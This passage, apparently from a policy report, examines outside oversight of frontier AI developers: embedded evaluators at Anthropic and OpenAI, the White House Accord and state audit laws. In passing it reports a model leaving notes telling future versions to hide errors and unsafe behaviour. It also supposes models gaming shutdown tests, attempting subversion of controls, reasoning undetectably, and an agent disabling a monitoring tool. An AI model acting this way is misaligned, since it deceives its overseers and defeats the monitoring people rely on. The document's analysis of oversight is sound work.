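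Brundage and colleagues designed the levels partly to meet this objection. Every report would state its scope, its level and the assumptions the auditor did not test, so readers would know what they still had to take on trust. This would improve on a system card that reduces an evaluator's work to a paragraph.

But readers may see the level as a safety grade, and most published conclusions may be favourable, because companies would have a chance to fix problems before publication. Even if an AAL-1 report on the monitoring claim stated plainly that the auditor had relied on the company's word for "all", the company could quote the favourable conclusion to its customers and leave out that caveat.

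## The proposal to place outside evaluators inside the companies

An auditor at the lowest assurance level has to take much of what a company says on trust. An evaluator embedded in the company could check more of it directly. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators in, but on very different terms.

### Why tests of the finished model come too late

Evaluators usually test a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued on 29 September 2026 that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. METR had similarly warned in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release.

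The attack fits this argument well, since a pre-release test would not have covered the research model behind most of it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, believe outside observers stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the attack. That is harder to show, because OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider would get and did not prevent it. An embedded evaluator would have had to check something the staff weren't checking, or insist on a concern they had set aside.

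With access to training records, evaluators can also answer questions that they cannot settle by testing the finished model. Suppose a model lets testers shut it down every time they try. It may accept shutdown in general, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that particular test, and the score would be the same either way. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research said that outsiders need material such as training data and evaluation logs to tell the difference.

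OpenAI found a related problem in its own training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A test of the final version might not reveal whether further training had removed this behaviour or only hidden it. OpenAI published the finding itself, so company staff can evidently catch such behaviour, but outsiders don't know how many similar findings remain unpublished.

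Risk also depends on what people in the company do. A model that tries to get around its limits is less dangerous where staff monitor every agent than where they can switch the monitoring off. Anthropic gave this as one reason for embedding evaluators when it announced its partnership with Accenture. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic expects the evaluators to follow the decisions behind a model, talk to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

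According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators station examiners inside it. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic invited its evaluators, whereas regulators send examiners to banks.

Outside evaluators can vouch for a company's claims without exposing its secrets. The company could instead hire more safety staff, who would know its systems better, and Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. Apollo wants evaluators to build expertise in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and use it at several companies. It acknowledges that this only works if outside reviews of training become the norm.

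### The pledges and the open letter

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's commitment on 12 September 2026, in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it with "employee-like access". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few entities control oversight.

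Neither pledge settled the details. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed some in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage. They set five conditions:

- Independence. AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
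- A range of views. Each company takes in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them disclose where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Transparency. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and the redaction process has a time limit.
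- Protection from retaliation. An evaluator who reaches an unflattering conclusion need not fear a vindictive lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
- Access. Evaluators see what a senior employee doing the same kind of risk assessment would see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one.

The independence condition allows a company to pay an evaluator a flat fee, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The evaluator could still come to depend on the fee, so the condition is looser than it may sound.

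The signatories want these conditions standardised and enforced, and they cite AEF-1 as an example of a standard that sets them. Transluce, METR and SecureBio adopted it early. An evaluator can also use AEF-1 to describe an arrangement that falls short of it, as Transluce plans to do for its work at OpenAI. Readers then know what the conditions were but still have to judge whether they were good enough.

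The letter is a useful yardstick partly because people from the evaluators signed it, including Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, and Charles Foster of METR's policy staff. All signed in a personal capacity. Within two months, both organisations had accepted actual terms.

### METR at Anthropic

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that redactions and limits on access be disclosed.

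Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on misalignment. It cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may object to redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

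Anthropic does not give the evaluators access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, a drawback of the shared expertise Apollo recommends. This could matter for safety, because a model designed to do more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text would be harder to monitor. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it, so METR depends on Anthropic's judgement of the stakes.

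Other evaluators get less from Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio is in the lowest. SecureBio, a specialist on one of the gravest risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It currently needs Anthropic's permission to publish, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. The terms METR obtained therefore do not describe Anthropic's practice as a whole.

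### The four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI calls them "embedded assessors". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI reasons that access to internal material gives outsiders the context to find failures the company had not anticipated.

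Apollo has the broadest question of the four. It will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls that keep it, or later versions of it, under human direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
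4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about detection supports the others, because clean test results and internal records show much less if a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning. It may also be the most at risk, since Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse.

To check the claim about training, Apollo will receive relevant code, data and training run results, including the model's reasoning, where it exists, and the rewards it received. Apollo could look for cases where a model earned a high reward after getting around a control. It will also be able to query checkpoints saved partway through training, which may show when a behavior appeared. This access covers only the models and periods agreed with OpenAI, so Apollo could reach correct findings about these and still know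 nothing about other training runs.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. METR can sample checkpoints from this run, read records of training and testing, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within those limits. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes a further assessment, which would examine whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise dangerous behaviour. METR and OpenAI were still discussing its scope at the time.

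OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. An evaluator with that access could change part of the training and see whether the bad behaviour disappeared. OpenAI's description of METR's access mentions checkpoints and records, which are more useful for detecting a problem than for finding its cause.

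Transluce will examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms of the four. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the available models and request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

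Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

The table compares these arrangements. A dash means that coverage of the agreement does not give the term. Transluce's announcement has no rule on conversations with OpenAI's staff, so that entry comes from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

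| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | – | – | – |
| Duration | – | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Systems open | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, data and training records; monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; selected tests; transcripts; safety case documents | Model internals |
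| Systems closed | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope; material withheld for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Other training runs, in the first phase | Anything beyond the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request | – |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
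| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | – | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Will publish findings as work proceeds |

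### How the arrangements measure up

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the letter's condition, although the signatories made no exception for model architecture. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo also wanted employee-level access, including access to records that a developer might prefer to hide, and it calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

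The arrangements for evaluators' independence vary more than the companies' announcements suggest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve each team member. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could use a broad term like "confidentiality" to keep out a known critic.

Goodfire is the least like an independent evaluator, because its main audience is the company it works with. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its findings are better read as help with OpenAI's research than as a check on it. Accenture's independence is also questionable. Anthropic pays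 it, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, which seems to conflict with the letter's rule against other significant business.

OpenAI gives substantial access to more organisations than Anthropic does. But its initial assessments all deal with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assessors was brought in to study biological weapons, for example, so the range of expertise is narrower than one might expect from their number.

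Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these models are a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an internal model, it could not include the result in its public report. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns to that committee directly. This partly meets the letter's demand for unfiltered contact with the board. The board can act on problems it knows about, but the public would still have to trust it to do so.

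OpenAI may also ask Transluce to redact any "other non-public information", a phrase that covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can disclose that redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo has a somewhat better safeguard, because OpenAI agreed not to redact a finding simply for being unfavourable. But a company can usually find another reason to redact a finding, and Apollo cannot overrule it.

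Protection from retaliation is the least developed part of the proposal. Transluce's published terms set out how to escalate a dispute but contain no promise of future access after a critical report. The two sides plan to begin a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating access for the next. METR is more financially secure than most evaluators, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on companies for access to their models.

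### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary document that company heads signed in September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He thinks this looks like a retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

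Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the main complaint, which is that OpenAI's assessors must stay within an agreed list, while an employee can follow a question from one system to another.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the first objection. The second is weaker, because Goodfire needs to see inside a model and Transluce needs to see OpenAI's tests, so identical access would make little sense. Identical rights to publish and to speak to staff would be easier to arrange and would let readers compare the reports.

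Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, criticized the restrictions on staff contact, telling NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She wants evaluators to interview staff because employees can point out what the evaluators have missed. She also said that no assessor could read employees' messages to one another on Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report.

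This could matter for Apollo's claim about internal use. For example, an engineer might see an agent disable a monitoring tool, restart the tool and mention it to a colleague on Slack. If the monitors recorded nothing, the incident would not appear in the official records. Apollo would be unable to find the Slack message. If the engineer approached Apollo but was not on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo could then publish the engineer's account only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established the facts independently.

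The rule on confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal a secret unrelated to safety. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The requirement to involve OpenAI is harder to defend, because an employee with a complaint about the company may stay silent. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but they would first have to know whom to ask for.

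OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Short pilots are a sensible way to find practical problems. But the letter had set out minimum conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already given METR broader access. The lack of an agreed standard therefore only partly explains why OpenAI is going more slowly, though it may have good reasons to.

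### Too few people, working too closely

A small team can make only limited use of even generous access. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. They would receive as much material as employees do, and would spend most of their time keeping up with it while also designing their own tests. He thinks Anthropic's comparison with banking weakens its case, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners whose members rotate. This is only his professional opinion, but it is supported by the earlier investigation at OpenAI, where three people had to leave most of their reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

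Giving more people access would also create more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation with staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI is a more attractive target than one that only tests finished products, so the companies have some good reason to be cautious about sharing details of architecture and training methods.

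Working beside the same people every day may also soften an evaluator's judgement of them. An evaluator who sees how hard the safety team works and why it made each compromise may write a fairer report, but may also accept the company's view of which risks matter, or raise a problem quietly and leave it out of the report. Rules about money or ownership would not forbid either.

The field is already close-knit. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its connections with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. That addresses the financial concern, but friendships and the hope of being invited back could still influence evaluators.

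METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's claims about automated research and still questioned whether the company was below its own threshold, which is some evidence that evaluators can work closely with a company without becoming lenient. But one critical report can't show how months in the same office would affect a team's judgment, particularly on smaller matters that are left out of the main findings.

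Some of the security rules may make the problem worse. According to Clubic, METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves mostly Anthropic employees as the people best able to challenge the team's conclusions. METR could rotate its staff, as bank examiners do, or give a colleague outside the building clearance to read the evidence and argue against the draft. If staff rotated, each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works, and Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks.

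## The proposal to require audits by law

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation, and any company can decline to invite them. A law could require every large developer to accept outside checks, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to pass one. The federal government has so far preferred to rely on developers' promises.

### The White House Accord

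On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company commits to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
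- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that problems are fixed.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which has an outside auditor assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This task is narrower than it may sound, because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore confirm that a filter blocks every request on the company's list without asking whether the list is long enough.

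The accord also lets the company choose the outsider and the method. Because the text allows "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a company might meet the commitment with either a full audit or a six-week pilot. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments mentions publishing them.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legal duty, so no authority can enforce it or fine a signatory that never hires an auditor. Public pressure works best when other people can see a broken promise, but the audit reports may stay inside the company.

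### The case for voluntary commitments

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audit and review. He has a point about coverage, since the signatories include xAI, which received an F in the Future of Life Institute's summer grades and might not have accepted outside checks on its own.

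Supporters also see the accord as a way to learn what works. The signatories will meet to develop standards, and they concede in the text that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Anthropic similarly argued in 2024 that the law would eventually require outside testing, but that industry, government and academics should first try out a system and gather evidence, because nobody yet knew which standards to apply.

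Voluntary action also has the advantage of speed. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the companies to agree on a framework for slowing development that third parties could verify. They asked for voluntary action because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but said the framework would not replace legislation.

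A second federal scheme shows that voluntary arrangements can leave outsiders unable to tell how demanding the tests are. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government gets early access to frontier models through a voluntary framework that it has kept confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than two dozen other organisations asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that national security might justify withholding parts, but wanted to know the standards and the procedure. The signatories included Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree on regulation.

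### The case for compulsion

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state used as a basis for its legislation, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It held that transparency alone was not enough, and cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies that distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. A company that writes its own safety reports can also mislead the public without lying, by choosing which tests to describe.

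California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) warns that without outside verification, the state may be able to act only on fairly egregious breaches. This seems right for violations that leave no public trace. If a company skipped a test that its framework promised, regulators would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

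Anthropic has also changed its position. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that the risks he had once described in the abstract were now "clearly here". He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

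Anthropic published a more detailed scheme with the essay. Within six months of a law taking effect, each covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would receive the company's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and get reasonable answers to relevant questions. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the analysis, the redactions and any disagreement with the company's rating of each risk.

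The proposed audits closely resemble what METR already does at Anthropic. A law requiring them would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. This is a reason to examine the details, but it does not count against the idea itself. The law would also remove the disadvantage a careful company faces when it pays for outside scrutiny and its rivals do not.

### What the laws require

American law has moved only partway towards requiring audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments recur in state bills and foreign rules. Compulsory outside checks are rarer. The table lists the main laws, with California's two newest acts shown separately because they regulate auditors instead of developers.

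| Law | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Who may do it | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Whether the company follows its own safety framework, every year from 2028 | An independent third party retained by the company | Framework, transparency reports and audit results, under rules in the act | Civil penalties |
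| California SB 53 | As in Illinois | Nothing compulsory | – | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in Illinois | Nothing compulsory | – | Framework and transparency reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The model's risks, for companies that sign the code | Qualified independent evaluators | Summaries, where needed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
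| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law on AI | The company's controls, if it has an audit | From 2029, registered auditors only | The auditor's details and procedures | Removal from the register |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | The risks of an AI system, if a company asks | Organisations designated by the state | Requirements for designation | Loss of the designation |

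**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws, and the audit is one of its main additions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the combined total for the original training and any material changes to the model, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting the work into stages.

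Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that the auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act requires the framework to address catastrophic risks and safeguards against them, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The last subject matters because it lets an auditor ask how the framework applied to an unreleased model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

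The company still decides how demanding the framework is. If it promises to isolate every agent during hacking tests, an auditor can look for one that was not isolated, but a promise of "appropriate" isolation leaves much less to check. A compulsory audit might therefore push companies towards vaguer promises, which are harder to break. The guidance that Illinois's emergency management agency is to issue could counter this, but only if it makes vague language harder to use.

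An annual audit will lag behind new models, although it could still reveal whether staff routinely skip a required step. Enforcement depends largely on the state, because private individuals cannot sue under the act and some related information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. A July 2025 draft of the bill would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The legislature dropped this requirement before passing the bill. Illinois has now adopted a similar requirement that starts in 2028.

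The RAISE Act likewise has no audit requirement. The maximum fine in California is also small. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, would pay at most 0.2% of that for one violation. A large company might care more about the publicity than the fine.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, but companies that choose to sign the accompanying code of practice must use one, with two exceptions. A company may go without if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but a company that starts looking late or offers unattractive terms could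 use it as an excuse.

Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and companies cannot limit this power by contract.

Under the European code, outside evaluators test the model and may find a danger that the company missed, while auditors under the Illinois act examine whether the company kept its commitments. A company could do well on one check and badly on the other, for example by following a weak framework exactly. Brundage and colleagues propose that one auditor do both.

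Congress was still considering how to regulate AI when Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Trump in September. Companies therefore face what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork of state laws. The burden is smaller than that term suggests because the three state laws share much of their wording. But if a second state adopted its own audit rules, a company could easily have to undergo two similar audits.

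### California's register of auditors

A law that requires audits also needs rules about who may carry them out. California has written such rules, although it does not yet require frontier developers to have an audit. Governor Newsom signed two acts on the subject on 9 September 2026.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Under the independence rules reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not have a financial or business relationship that would be expected to impair its judgement, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the audited work while employed by the company in the previous 12 months.

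Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit, but they may afterwards. An earlier draft barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company has some reason to avoid offending it.

The auditor must report the results, any deficiencies, how the company could fix them, and any gaps in the auditor's access. SecureBio made this last kind of disclosure about its shortened test of Astra. But the auditor's report goes to the company, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. The state publishes the auditor's registration details and procedures instead.

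The main sanction is removal from the register, after notice and a chance to correct the problem. The state may also refer a case to the attorney general. Members of the public can report misconduct, and an auditor may not punish employees who do. This is a modest version of the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose, because the state can investigate complaints but has no duty to inspect audits routinely. Licensed accountants may instead follow their profession's rules, and their own board investigates them.

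### Licensed private verifiers

California's other act, SB 813, grew out of a more ambitious proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private organisations to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one licensed organisation, which would write detailed rules and check that the developer followed them. The organisations would compete for business, which should reward those that find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise them and withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

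The division of labour is attractive because officials may know what they want to prevent without knowing how to test for it. For example, a legislature can decide that no model should help an amateur make a biological weapon, but it is poorly placed to decide how many virologists should try to get past the safeguards, and for how long.

Competition could also reward verifiers for less demanding audits. Suppose one verifier requires a month of attacks on the safeguards and another accepts a questionnaire and two days of tests. If both certificates bring the same benefits, a company in a hurry has a reason to choose the second. Other verifiers would then lose customers unless they relaxed their own requirements.

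Clark and Hadfield propose that the government police the verifiers by their results. This could work for common harms. If customers of one verifier suffered twice as many data breaches as customers of another, officials could see the difference within a year or two. Catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. A lenient verifier and a strict one might both have a perfect record until the first disaster. Officials would therefore have to examine the verifiers' work directly, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to let them do without.

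The first serious version of SB 813, in spring 2025, would have made this problem worse. California's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models for three years at a time. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, each body would have worked from its own plan, which the attorney general could not modify, and would have audited its own independence from industry.

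According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill would have let a developer whose certified model injured someone use the certificate as a defence against liability. An amended version would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under either version, a certificate from the most lenient verifier would have protected a developer in court almost as well as one from the strictest.

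The legislature later removed the protection, and in August 2026 it also removed a planned state commission that would have written safety standards. The act that passed requires a state agency to draw up criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The organizations must be able to assess risk, employ qualified people and manage conflicts of interest. Developers do not have to hire these organizations, which may charge the companies they assess market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

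California has therefore kept the licensed verifiers from Clark and Hadfield's proposal but dropped both the duty to use them and the outcome set by government. Companies may still find verification useful as a mark of quality. A court may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. This weakens the incentive to shop for a lenient verifier, because an injured person's lawyers can show the court how little the verifier did.

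The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the bill in its nearly final form. It argued that the state should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before it designates anyone to perform them. It also objected that the bill would not require applicants to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. It feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case a court later asked why they had none.

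The objection about qualifications is a good one, because a state designation suggests competence to people who cannot judge it for themselves. The agency could address much of it when it writes the criteria. The fear of lawsuits is a less persuasive argument against audits, since a company that expects a court to examine its precautions has a reason to take some. The alliance prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, but companies carry these out themselves, so they would not address the argument for outside verification.

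### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Compulsory audits of software have already had one substantial trial. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual independent audits of the automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The auditor tests for bias by race and sex by comparing how often the tool selects people from each group. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

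*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or just under 5%. Only 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or has ignored the law. Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for acceptable differences between groups. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

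The city did little to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

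Audit requirements should be easier to enforce for frontier AI developers than for New York City employers. The city has many thousands of employers, while only a handful of companies have both the revenue and the computing power to fall under the Illinois law. Regulators know which companies these are, so a missing audit would be obvious. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars also can't plausibly claim to be unaware of the requirement.

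An Illinois audit would be harder than one under New York's Local Law 144, which specifies the ratio auditors must calculate. The Illinois auditor would have to judge whether a company had followed a framework that may run to dozens of pages. The company would also make some decisions that outsiders cannot see, such as whether an internal test counts as use of a frontier model or whether a change is large enough to require a new report. Similar discretion made the New York results impossible to interpret, and it could do the same in Illinois even if every company filed its audit on time.

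The evidence on complaints is the most relevant to safety audits. Job applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, so they rarely complain. The public would know even less about a dangerous model used only inside a company. A regulator that waits for complaints would depend on employees to report problems, which makes the whistleblower protections in the Illinois act more important than they may seem next to its audit requirement. The regulator would also need staff who can read an audit critically, since the comptroller found 16 more potential violations than the city did at the same companies.

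### What California must still decide

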